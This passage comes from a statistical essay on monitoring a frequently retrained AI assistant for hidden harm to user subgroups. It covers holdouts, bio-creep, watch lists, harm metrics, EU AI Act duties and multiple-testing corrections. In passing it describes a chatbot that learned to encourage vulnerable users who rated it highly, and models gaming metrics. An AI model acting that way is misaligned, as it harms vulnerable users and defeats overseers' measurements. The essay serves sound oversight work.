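When badly served users leave, they also drop out of the comparison between versions. Suppose 1,000 members of a small group receive each checkpoint, and each person brings one task. The old checkpoint completes 80% of the tasks. The new one would complete 85% for 700 people and 40% for the other 300, which is 71.5% overall. If 200 of those 300 give up before the operator measures anything, the new checkpoint's success rate among the remaining 800 is 79.4%, so the measured drop is about 0.6 percentage points instead of 8.5.

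The operator can fix this by counting everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they stayed. If the operator counts the 200 who left as failures, the new checkpoint scores 63.5%. That may be too harsh, because some people leave after getting what they came for. Random assignment makes ordinary departures about equally common in both arms, but if more people leave one arm, that version could have either driven them away or solved their problems sooner. The operator also has to decide what to record for people who left and so have no value for a measure such as satisfaction. Including people who never used the changed feature also adds noise.

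Dmitriev and colleagues describe a simple check that can reveal missing people, which is to compare the number of users counted in each arm with the number the operator planned. A difference too large to be chance is called a sample ratio mismatch, and it usually makes the whole experiment invalid. The check needs to be repeated within subgroups. In a test with 50,000 users per arm, losing 200 people from one arm gives a z of about 0.6, which is unremarkable. If all 200 come from a subgroup with 1,000 users per arm, the z within that subgroup is about 4.7.

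### When the pooled figure is right

Splitting the results into slices can itself lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the rows in the table of easy and hard tasks were instead short and long conversations, and the operator had assigned the tasks at random. The new checkpoint finishes 900 of its 1,000 tasks in a short conversation, and the old one only 100. The new checkpoint still has the lower success rate in both rows and still completes more tasks overall, 83.7% against 54%, but this time it is the better one. The comparison within rows is misleading because the new checkpoint's long conversations are the few problems it couldn't solve quickly, while the old checkpoint's include many ordinary problems.

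Both stories fit the same numbers, so no statistical test can show which is right. The monitor has to know what caused what. A task's difficulty is already fixed when the optimiser chooses a version, and it affects that choice, so the comparison has to correct for it. The length of a conversation is partly a result of the version, so correcting for it removes some of the effect the monitor is meant to measure. Slices should therefore be based on information from before a person first used the new version, such as their device or past activity. Even the questions people ask become unsuitable for slicing after a while, because users who get poor answers to hard questions may stop asking them.

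A well-known study of kidney stones, which Jadidinejad and colleagues retell, has the same structure as the easy and hard tasks. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive treatment for both small stones (93% vs. 87%) and large ones (73% vs. 69%). Its overall success rate was lower (78% vs. 83%) because surgeons had used it mainly on large stones. Stone size came before the choice of treatment, so the comparisons within each size are the ones to trust.

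The right figure also depends on the decision. Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is part of what an advertiser wants to test, because the platform will also choose the audience when the campaign runs. Braun and Schwartz accept this for an advertiser who only wants to know which ad will perform better on that platform, provided the algorithm stays the same. They reject it for anyone trying to learn which message works better in general.

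An operator who plans to keep the optimiser likewise needs to test the optimised mixture of checkpoints as a whole. In the first example, the two checkpoints together completed 1,377 of 2,000 tasks, or about 69%, while the old checkpoint alone would have completed 70%. Randomly assigning some users to the old checkpoint alone and others to the optimised mixture would reveal this difference, whereas comparing the checkpoints' separate completion rates of 83.7% and 54% does not.

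### Losses too small to see

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a steady decline, even if each comparison is sound. Suppose the operator updates the system every five hours, and each update lowers a group's success rate by 0.1 points. The group then loses about 3.4 points a week, over about 34 updates. By the sample-size rule given earlier, detecting a single fall of 0.1 points from 80% would take about 2.6 million members of the group in each arm. Detecting the whole week's loss would take about 2,200 in each arm, but the monitor would have to compare the latest checkpoint with the one from a week earlier.

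Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Regulators may approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, a series of small permitted losses can add up to a large one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for updates to diagnostic algorithms.

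Sensitivity is the share of sick people that an algorithm correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and worsened the other by no more than 5 points. In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated between proposals. When the approval rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72% over 200 rounds, even though the rule approved only about nine updates. Comparing each proposal with every version approved so far kept both measures at about 78%.

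Comparing proposals only with the original version also worked in that simulation, but it failed in another where the proposals first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. The original scored about 70%, so once the system had improved well beyond that, a proposal could be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. The rule approved more than 40 updates and left the system at 75%, while rules that compared proposals with more recent versions left it at about 80%. A monitor therefore needs to compare proposals with both a fixed old version, to detect slow decline, and the current version, to protect later gains.

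Extra comparisons slow down good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, the stricter rules, which also limited mistaken approvals more tightly, averaged about 1.5 points lower over the period than comparing only with the latest version. Most of the simulations assumed that patients didn't change. In one where the better version varied over time, the stricter rule did slightly worse on average than never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough expert review every couple of years. A system updated every five hours would go through thousands of updates between reviews.

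### Keeping some users on an old version

Researchers can run an old diagnostic algorithm on new patients' scans because the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on which algorithm reads them. But an assistant's success often depends on how people react to its replies, so some people have to keep using the old version for it to be compared with the new one. A holdout is a randomly chosen set of users whom the operator keeps on a fixed earlier checkpoint.

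The holdout can be much smaller than the rest of the user base. When one arm is far larger than the other, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one, which needs only about half the number of users given by the usual rule. Detecting a loss of 3.4 points in a group that makes up 2% of users requires about 1,100 members of that group in the holdout. A random holdout would need about 55,000 people to include that many, or 0.55% of a service with 10 million users.

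A small holdout can itself create bias. In an example from Microsoft's slides, two versions share a cache, a store of recently used pages. The version with more traffic fills more of the cache and so runs faster. An old checkpoint with 0.55% of the traffic could seem slow for this reason alone. Teams can look for such faults with an A/A test, in which both arms get the same version and should show no difference beyond chance. Several teams at Microsoft failed this test when they first joined the company's experiment system.

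The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable cookies, survivorship bias and selection bias among the problems. A website that recognises people by a cookie, a small file in their browser, may put them in the other arm after they delete it, which mixes the arms and hides differences. Login accounts largely avoid this. Survivorship bias arises when different kinds of people leave each arm, and still counting those who left only partly corrects it. A holdout of long-standing users also provides little evidence about newcomers unless the operator randomly assigns some newcomers to it.

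No single holdout length suits every system, because a holdout has to last long enough for the harm to appear, which may be months for a security flaw in code. The operator could start a new holdout each month and release the previous members, so that nobody stays on an old version for long. Each holdout would then measure only one month's change, and the monitor would have to add up twelve of these changes to see a year's decline. The standard error of that total would be about three and a half times that of a single month's change.

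The main objection to holdouts is that they deny people improvements, but many changes aren't improvements. About a third of the ideas Microsoft tested made things significantly better, a third made no significant difference and a third made things worse. This reply is weaker for updates that have already passed an A/B test, although some of those are false positives, and even updates that do improve the average can harm a small group.

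When updates do help, people kept on an old version can miss a large benefit. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm learned from a growing set of patients. Its first version identified 57% of sick people, and the versions in use at the end identified about 95%. Keeping patients on the first version throughout would have been hard to defend. An operator can reduce this harm by ending a holdout early if the new version proves much better for the people in it, and by giving urgent safety fixes to everyone. If both arms receive the same fix, the difference between them still measures the effect of the other updates.

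## Choosing in advance which groups and which harms to watch

A fair comparison between versions protects only the groups that someone has chosen to measure. Before any results arrive, the monitor therefore needs a short written watch list of slices, each with a harm metric and the largest loss the operator will tolerate. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this kind of evaluation confirmatory, because it tests stated hypotheses and can give conclusive evidence. An exploratory evaluation has a freer design but can only suggest what to test next. They regard most well-known studies of how AI performs across groups as exploratory, and think confirmatory ones are most feasible for a few salient groups. Finding harm in slices that aren't on the list requires a separate search.

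Confirmatory evaluations are hard partly because groups differ in many ways at once. The US standards agency NIST found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match photos of Asian people than photos of Black or white people, but this may be because the time between the paired photos also differed between the groups. Monitoring with a random split is easier because it compares two versions of the system within the same group. The split can show that an update harmed speakers of a dialect, but not whether the cause was the dialect or the older phones that many of them own.

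### Where candidates come from

Operators can choose some of the groups to watch from discrimination law, because they may be held responsible for harm that falls on people of one sex, ethnic origin or religion. Regulators sometimes name the groups. For example, Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

Evaluators can add groups to the list by looking at where similar systems have failed. Five commercial speech recognisers made far more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. Three commercial programs that guess gender from a photo made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. An evaluator who looked at skin tone and gender separately would have underestimated the problem for darker-skinned women, so the list should include some combinations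 of traits.

Whoever monitors the system can also start from the reward signals and ask, for each one, which users would give positive feedback to a bad reply. Someone who wants encouragement to gamble can give a thumbs-up to a reply that provides it, and a beginner can keep a code edit because they don't see its security flaw. The people who built the system are best placed to answer this question, but outsiders may know of groups that the builders have overlooked.

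Finally, some people would suffer badly from an ordinary mistake. For example, a wrong answer about drug doses is much more dangerous to a patient than to a novelist researching a book.

### Ranking the candidates

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a reasonable top grade for severity. It includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For probability, the monitor can consider how many people are exposed and whether there is a plausible mechanism by which training would hurt them. The monitor also needs to know how large a loss must be for the test to detect it.

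That last quantity follows from the reasoning behind the sample-size rule. With n users in each arm and an outcome variance of σ², the standard error of the difference between arms is √(2σ²/n). For the estimate to exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), because the estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true effect only 20% of the time. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives the rule, n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ².

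At an 80% success rate, where σ² is 0.16, detecting a 20-point loss takes 16 × 0.16 / 0.2² = 64 users per arm, and detecting a one-point loss takes 25,600. The figures given earlier were slightly higher because they were based on the average of the variances before and after the loss. Testing several slices requires a stricter threshold and therefore more users.

Solving for δ instead gives the smallest loss that can be reliably detected in a slice of a given size. At an 80% success rate, this is 1.6/√n. The table applies this formula to five slices of the hypothetical assistant, tested on 50,000 users per arm. The grades and group sizes are invented.

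| Rank | Slice | Severity | Mechanism | Users per arm | Smallest detectable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who show distress or dependence on the assistant | High | Shown in simulation | 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 2 | People who write in a minority dialect | Medium | Shown in simulation | 2,000 | 3.6 |
| 3 | Beginners asking for code | Medium | Plausible | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 4 | Blind people who use screen readers | Medium | Plausible | 250 | 10.1 |
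| 5 | Owners of old phones | Low | Plausible | 5,000 | 2.3 |

The mechanisms for the first three are familiar. Training teaches the system to identify people who reward harmful behavior, people who are badly served leave, and beginners keep flawed code. Screen-reader users could lose out if most people reward answers full of tables and diagrams, which are awkward to hear read aloud. Longer replies could be slow on old phones, and Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn list site speed among the factors that affect how evenly people benefit from a site.

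The ranking goes by severity, then mechanism, then exposure. Exposure decides only between beginners and screen-reader users, who tie on the other two. An operator could instead multiply severity by the number of people to estimate total harm, but this favours large slices, which the aggregate metric already partly protects. A loss for 10% of users moves the average five times as much as the same loss for 2%.

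Detectability should determine how the operator monitors a slice, but it does not affect the slice's rank. If it did, owners of old phones would tie for first place and screen-reader users would come last, only because there are few of them. A test with 250 screen-reader users per arm will often miss a loss of less than ten points, so the operator could run it for longer, enrol a larger share of these users or pay some of them to try new versions.

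### Harm metrics

The training reward is a poor measure of harm for any of these slices. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, for example, the users whom the chatbot harmed gave it high ratings. Each slice needs a harm measure that training does not directly optimize.

| Slice | Why the reward misses the harm | Harm metric | Delay | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress or dependence | Some approve of harmful encouragement | Clinicians' review of conversations | Days | Reviewers' mistakes |
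| Minority dialect | People who leave stop giving ratings | Share still active, out of everyone assigned | A month | People leave for other reasons |
| Beginners' code | They keep edits with hidden flaws | Security flaws found later | Months | Other people's later changes |
| Screen readers | Most raters like the troublesome layouts | Complaints and paid trials | Days to weeks | Few people complain |
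| Old phones | Ratings may reflect the answer, not the wait | Time until the reply appears | Almost none | Network conditions |

Delayed outcomes are the closest measure of the harm, but they make it hard to tell which update caused it. By the time security flaws surface, the operator may have released hundreds of checkpoints, so the count of flaws is useful mainly for comparing a holdout group with everyone else.

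Expert review is faster, but reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an update doubles the true failure rate in a slice from 20% to 40%. Reviewers, who don't know which version they are reading, catch 80% of the failures and wrongly flag 5% of the good conversations. The share they flag rises from 20% to 35%, a difference of 15 points instead of the true 20. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 140 conversations per arm instead of 80. At ten minutes each, reading all 280 takes about 47 hours.

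Complaints are easy to collect, but most people don't complain. If one failure in 20 leads to a complaint, the same doubling of failures raises the complaint rate from 1% to 2%. Detecting that increase takes about 2,400 users per arm, but a slice that makes up 2% of this assistant's users has only 1,000. People also can't complain about harm they haven't noticed. One serious complaint may still justify an investigation, but a low complaint rate is weak evidence of safety.

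### Guardrails

Such measures could be added to the guardrail metrics that A/B testing teams already track. Dmitriev and colleagues describe these as metrics that don't clearly indicate success but that a release should not significantly harm. They explain that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics per test but use only a handful to decide on a release, and that some of the others are guardrails. Page-loading time is a typical example. Teams accept the slight slowdown that almost any new feature causes, but they generally don't allow a large one.

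A harm metric on the watch list can work as a guardrail if the monitor computes it within the slice, since an average over everyone can mask harm to a subgroup. It also helps to average users' individual rates, which Dmitriev and colleagues prefer to dividing total successes by total attempts. Each user then counts equally, so the activity of a few heavy users can't obscure what happens to the rest.

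If only a statistically significant loss blocks a release, the smallest slices get the least protection. A better rule is to require evidence that any loss is smaller than the agreed limit. Suppose a slice with 1,000 users per arm shows no change in its 80% success rate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 3.5. The update passes if the limit is a five-point loss, but if the limit is two points, the result is inconclusive and the operator has to gather more data or knowingly accept the risk.

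### Small groups that overlap

Combining attributes soon produces groups too small to measure. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into "other".

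Partial pooling is an alternative that estimates each group's result partly from the other groups. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = average + w × (group's own result − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the groups truly differ and s is the standard error of the group's own result. A large group has a small s, so w is close to 1 and the group's estimate stays close to its own result, while a tiny group has a large s and its estimate ends up near the average.

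Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, a regression that predicts each group's result from its sex, age band and ethnicity and from facts such as earlier hospital visits. It also has a separate term for each exact combination, and a penalty that keeps terms near zero unless the data support them. To test it, they treated records of 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. The regression and two simpler forms of pooling were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

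Pooling can hide the harm the monitor is meant to detect. In the running example, the harmed slice has lost 20 points while the average has risen by 0.58. Suppose τ is 3 points. With 1,000 users per arm, s is 2 points and w is 0.69, so the pooled estimate is a loss of about 14 points. With 50 users per arm, s is about 9 points and w is 0.10, so the estimated loss is 1.5 points. The simple formula is suited to cases where groups cluster around the average and extreme results are mostly due to chance. Masking produces a different pattern, in which nearly every group gains a little and one loses a lot.

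Herlihy and colleagues saw the same pull in speech recognition data, where their method moved the estimated error rate for Black men, the worst-served group, towards the mean. The separate term for each combination can counter this pull when the evidence is strong, but it rarely is for a small group. A sensible compromise is to use pooled figures to estimate the size of losses across many groups, and each group's own result to decide whether to raise an alarm.

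The speech data also show why a monitor should count people rather than conversations. The 4,282 recordings came from only 105 speakers. The researchers found that race and gender together produced errors beyond what each explained separately when they treated every recording as independent, but the evidence for this disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings.

Later work extends the method and adds cautions. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) evaluates systems built on language models using small-area estimation, which survey statisticians developed for regions with few respondents. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that standard confidence intervals were too narrow in very small subgroups, so a p-value just below 0.05 is weaker evidence there than it seems.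 According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), evaluators who ignore estimation error raise false alarms and overlook small but real disparities in large groups.

### Attributes the operator does not have

An assistant's operator often doesn't know its users' ethnicity, religion or health. It can ask them, but only some will answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. It can also guess, but wrong guesses mix the groups together, which makes harm to any one group look smaller than it is.

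Suppose a classifier tries to identify users with the trait shared by the harmed 2%. It recognises 90% of the people who have the trait and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. It therefore flags 6.7% of all users, and only 27% of those have the trait, even though the classifier sounds accurate. Averaging their 20-point loss with the one-point gain of the other flagged users gives a loss of 4.6 points, which is still easy to detect with 50,000 users per arm. If people with the trait lost three points instead, the average loss among flagged users would be 0.1 points, which would be too small to detect.

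If the classifier's error rates are known, the monitor can correct for the dilution and recover the 20-point loss, though with a standard error of about 4 points instead of 2. The correction assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the harm, which is often doubtful. For example, a dialect classifier most easily recognises the people who use the dialect most heavily, whom the assistant may serve worst. As with any slice, the classifier should use only information from before the test.

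Barocas and colleagues also raise ethical objections. Inferring someone's race or gender from outward signs imposes a label on them and can stigmatise the group. A dataset that records membership can be dangerous, and some people may not want the evaluation, whatever its benefits. One way to address these objections is to define the slice by what the operator observes, such as writing in a certain dialect, without treating it as a sign of ethnicity. The observed trait is often closer to the cause of the failure, but the operator then learns little about the social group, which may be what the law protects.

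### What European law requires and permits

Under the EU AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, have extra duties if the system keeps learning after release. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, they must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these loops can change the data a model receives. The spiral in which badly served users leave fits that description.

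The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* also requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for actively and systematically collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Neither article explicitly requires results for each subgroup, so a provider could monitor diligently and still look only at averages. A separate part of the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias.

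Most of this does not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, delays the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 monitoring checks compliance with those requirements, so it has little practical effect before then, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. If such a system gets a new checkpoint every few hours, whether it is covered will depend largely on whether routine updates count as a significant design change.

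The new Article 4a, which already applies, lets operators process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The older provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also permits, but does not require, such processing for other AI systems when the bias could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

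The operator may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose, so a monitor should first check whether observable slices are enough. The operator must also restrict access to the data and record why it was needed. It can't share the data with other parties, which makes outside review harder. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. This deletion rule suits a single audit better than ongoing monitoring of a system whose next update could bring the bias back.

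### Measuring inequality without groups

Some summaries need no group labels at all. The inequality measure that Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied to LinkedIn's experiments is the Atkinson index, which economists use for incomes. It has an adjustable parameter that sets how much weight the worst-off receive. At a moderate setting of 0.5, the formula is

index = 1 − (average of √x)² / (average of x)

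where x is each person's outcome. In the earlier example of ten people whose total visits double, the index is 0 if everyone goes from one visit a day to two. If four of them go to 4.4 visits and the other six fall to 0.4, the average is still two but the index is 0.26. The index does not show who lost.

The index suits counts such as visits better than success and failure. If each user brings a single task, x is either 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to 1 minus the success rate. In the running example, the index would then fall as the average rose, and the update would appear to reduce inequality. The monitor therefore needs a success rate for each user over many tasks. Even if those rates were known perfectly, the harm to the 2% would raise the index only from 0 to 0.0004. With 20 tasks per user, chance differences alone would produce an index of about 0.003 in both arms. When a small group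 suffers a large loss, a check based on even a rough guess at who belongs to it can be far more sensitive than the index.

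## Testing many groups at once

A watch list grows quickly once it includes places. Snapchat has users in 200-odd countries, and Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a tool for finding which of those countries respond unusually to a change. Suppose the hypothetical assistant's monitor also tests 200 slices, each at the usual 5% threshold, and an update harms none of them. About 10 will show a significant change by chance. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the monitor will raise over 300 false alarms a week. Half will look like improvements, but someone has to check those too, because a model can raise a metric by gaming it.

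Suppose one real harm occurs in the same week. A team that has time to investigate 20 alarms, and picks them at random, has about a 6% chance of reaching the real one. After a few weeks of finding nothing, the team may well stop looking. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each slice when many are tested.

### Which mistakes to limit

The family-wise error rate is the chance that a check produces any false alarm. For 200 independent, unharmed slices, each tested at the 5% level, it is above 99.99%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged slices that are unharmed, counting the share as zero when the monitor flags nothing. A monitor who limits this rate to 5% and flags 20 slices should expect about one of them to be unharmed.

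Limiting the family-wise rate makes sense if each alarm triggers something drastic, such as automatically restoring the old checkpoint. If people review the alarms from a list, a few false ones do little damage, and limiting the false discovery rate catches more real harm. Companies differ on which to use. Dmitriev and colleagues at Microsoft suggest a family-wise correction for slices, while Xie and colleagues chose the false discovery rate because they found the family-wise correction missed too much.

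Under either limit, most alarms can still be false. As with apparent improvements, the share that are real depends on how many updates have a real effect. If only 20 out of 1,000 updates do harm and the monitor catches them all, a 5% limit still permits false alarms after about 49 of the others. The false discovery rate stays near 5% because it is an average over all checks, and those that raise no alarm count as zero. Repeated checks on accumulating data need a further correction.

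### Three corrections on one set of results

Suppose the five slices on the assistant's watch list have the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest, and the target for the chosen error rate is 5%.

| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority dialect | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Beginners' code | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
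| Distress or dependence | 0.031 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Old phones | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Screen readers | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |
| **Slices flagged** | | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The Bonferroni method divides 5% by the number of slices, here five, and flags every slice with a p-value at or below the result, 0.01. Each unharmed slice then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm across the five slices is at most 5%. The method flags only the dialect slice.

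Holm's method starts with the same cutoff for the smallest p-value. After flagging that slice, it divides 0.05 by the four that remain, and the new cutoff of 0.0125 flags the beginners too. The next cutoff is 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and the method stops there because the distress slice's p-value is above it. Relaxing the cutoff after the first flag is safe. If the flagged slice was really harmed, at most four unharmed slices remain, and if it was a false alarm, the mistake has already happened.

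Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, under the same assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity. The gain is often small, though. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, applied both methods to 279 possible influences on house prices in Ames, Iowa, and both flagged the same 36.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with a cutoff of 5% × k/5, starting at the bottom of the table and working up. The screen-reader slice misses its cutoff of 0.05. The old-phone slice meets its cutoff of 0.04, so the method flags it and every slice above it, including the distress slice, which misses its own cutoff of 0.03. The method allows this because a cutoff of 0.04 for all five slices would produce at most 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 false alarms on average, which is 5% of the four slices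 flagged.

### Slices that overlap

A user can belong to several slices at once, so the same run of bad luck can make several of them look harmed. When outcomes are about equally variable, the correlation between two slices' results is roughly

users in both slices / √(users in one × users in the other)

If women make up half of a country's users, the results for that country and for its women have a correlation of about 0.7.

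Bonferroni's and Holm's guarantees hold however much the slices overlap, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never greater than the sum of the chances for each slice. But when the overlap is heavy, both methods are stricter than they need to be. A monitor can find a better threshold by randomly relabelling which users received which checkpoint, computing z for every slice, and recording the most extreme value. After repeating this a thousand times, it sets the threshold at the value exceeded in only 5% of the relabellings. If the 200 slices overlap so much that they behave like about 20 independent ones, the threshold will be around 3.0, compared with 3.7 under Bonferroni.

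Lei (2026) notes in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for one-sided tests when no correlation between slices is negative. Shared users can only produce positive correlations on a given metric, so the guarantee holds for a monitor who tests one metric for losses alone. Negative correlations can appear when the monitor compares each slice with the average, as the Snapchat tool does, because if one half of the users is above average, the other half must be below it.

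For about twenty years, statisticians believed that the guarantee held for two-sided tests under any correlation. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro in about 90 minutes, in which the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% when the limit is 1%. Lei then showed that with a 5% limit, the worst-case rate is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and at least 8.1% for one-sided tests with negative correlations. These cases are contrived, and an overshoot of this size would matter little to a monitoring team.

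The variation from check to check matters more. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, calculated that correlations of around 0.1 barely change the average share of false discoveries, but give the share in individual checks a standard deviation of about 60% of the intended level. Someone who aims for 10% could easily get 5% in one check and 15% in the next. The calculation assumes that the method flags a sizeable fraction of all slices, which would be unusual for a harm monitor.

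A monitor who wants a guarantee that holds however the slices' results depend on one another can divide the limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of slices. For 200 slices the sum is about 5.9, so a 5% limit becomes 0.85%. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes this correction as much more conservative than the ordinary method. The monitor can instead replace p-values with e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no harm. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* that the e-value version holds under any dependence and also allows repeated looks at the data.

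Overlapping slices cause a more practical problem that none of these corrections solves, because one harm can set off many alarms. Suppose an update harms owners of old phones in Brazil, and the monitor flags 19 slices that contain many of them, such as Brazil, Portuguese speakers and old phones. It also flags one unrelated slice by mistake. Only 5% of the alarms are false, as intended, but one of the two apparent problems the team has to investigate isn't real. Grouping overlapping alarms before counting them helps.

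### How strict to be

Correcting for multiple tests barely reduces the chance of detecting a large harm. A Bonferroni correction for 200 slices raises the threshold from a z of 1.96 to about 3.7. The 20-point loss in the running example has a z of about 10, which would exceed even the threshold for a million slices, about 5.5. Guarantees over unlimited numbers of groups need other methods.

Correction mainly reduces the chance of detecting moderate harms to small groups. Suppose a group with 1,000 users per arm loses five points. The uncorrected test has about a 76% chance of detecting the loss, and the corrected test has about a 16% chance. With 20,000 users per arm, either test would almost certainly detect it. To keep the same power at the higher threshold, a group needs about 2.6 times as many users, which a small group may not have.

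The case for a strict correction for multiple tests is that the team's attention is limited, and too many false alarms would keep it from dealing with real harm. Strictness also has a long tradition in medicine. The FDA, the US drug regulator, says in its statistical guidance that the plan for a confirmatory trial should either set out a correction or explain why none is needed. But the main danger there is approving a drug that doesn't work, so strictness protects patients. When the test is for harm from an update, strictness makes real harm easier to miss. The FDA acknowledges in the same guidance that trials generally lack the power to detect new adverse effects.

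An operator could even use correction to hide harm by padding the list of slices with irrelevant ones. Adding 1,800 to a list of 200 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.7 to 4.2. Anyone reviewing a monitoring system should therefore ask who chose the slices and when.

A good compromise is to set an alarm budget, the number of false alarms the team will accept per check, and divide it among the slices according to severity. If no slice is harmed, the expected number of false alarms per check equals the sum of the slices' cutoffs. At 34 checks a week, a total of 0.05 means about 1.7 false alarms a week, and a team that can handle five a week can set the total at about 0.15.

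The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose five of the 200 slices involve severe harm and the team gives them half of a 0.05 budget. Each gets a cutoff of 0.005, which lowers its threshold from 3.7 to 2.8. The other 195 slices share the rest, which raises their threshold only from 3.7 to 3.8.

The team can decide how far to loosen a cutoff by asking how many wasted investigations it would accept to catch one more harm. Suppose one update in 1,000 causes a loss in a severe slice large enough to give an average z of 4, or about 7.5 points with 1,000 users per arm.

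| Cutoff for the slice | Chance of catching the harm | False alarms per 1,000 updates | Extra false alarms per extra harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 63% | 0.25 | – |
| 0.005 | 88% | 5 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 50 | about 470 |

If the harm is that a chatbot encourages people in distress to hurt themselves, catching one more case seems worth 19 wasted investigations over more than two years of updates. Catching one more case of slow loading on old phones is probably not worth that many. The estimate of how often updates cause harm is a guess, but the team implicitly makes such a guess whenever it picks a threshold.

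### Testing in a hierarchy

When slices nest inside each other, the monitor can test the broad ones first and test a narrower slice only after flagging the one that contains it. Suppose the assistant's users live in 10 regions, each with 20 countries, and each country has three language groups. Each region gets a tenth of the 5% budget, or 0.5%. Each country gets a twentieth of its region's share, or 0.025%, and each language group gets a third of its country's share, or about 0.008%.

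This keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5% without requiring stricter cutoffs for the additional levels. The first false alarm on any branch must occur in an unharmed slice for which every larger slice containing it has real harm. Such slices never overlap, so their shares of the 5% can't add up to more than 5%. A Bonferroni correction across all 810 slices would have required each region to meet a cutoff of about 0.006%.

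However, testing the average for a region brings masking back, because small gains in 19 countries can hide a large loss in the twentieth, and the monitor then never tests the countries individually. The test for a region should instead check whether any country in it was harmed. Simes' test, which Hemerik describes, does this by flagging the region if the smallest of its 20 country p-values is at most 0.025%, or the second smallest is at most 0.05%, or the third smallest is at most 0.075%, and so on. Three countries with p-values of 0.07% would therefore flag the region, even though none of those p-values is low enough to do so alone.

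The hierarchy also has to group together the users who are harmed. Screen-reader users live in every region, so a loss that affects only them may be spread too thinly for the test to flag any country.

### Screening first, then confirming

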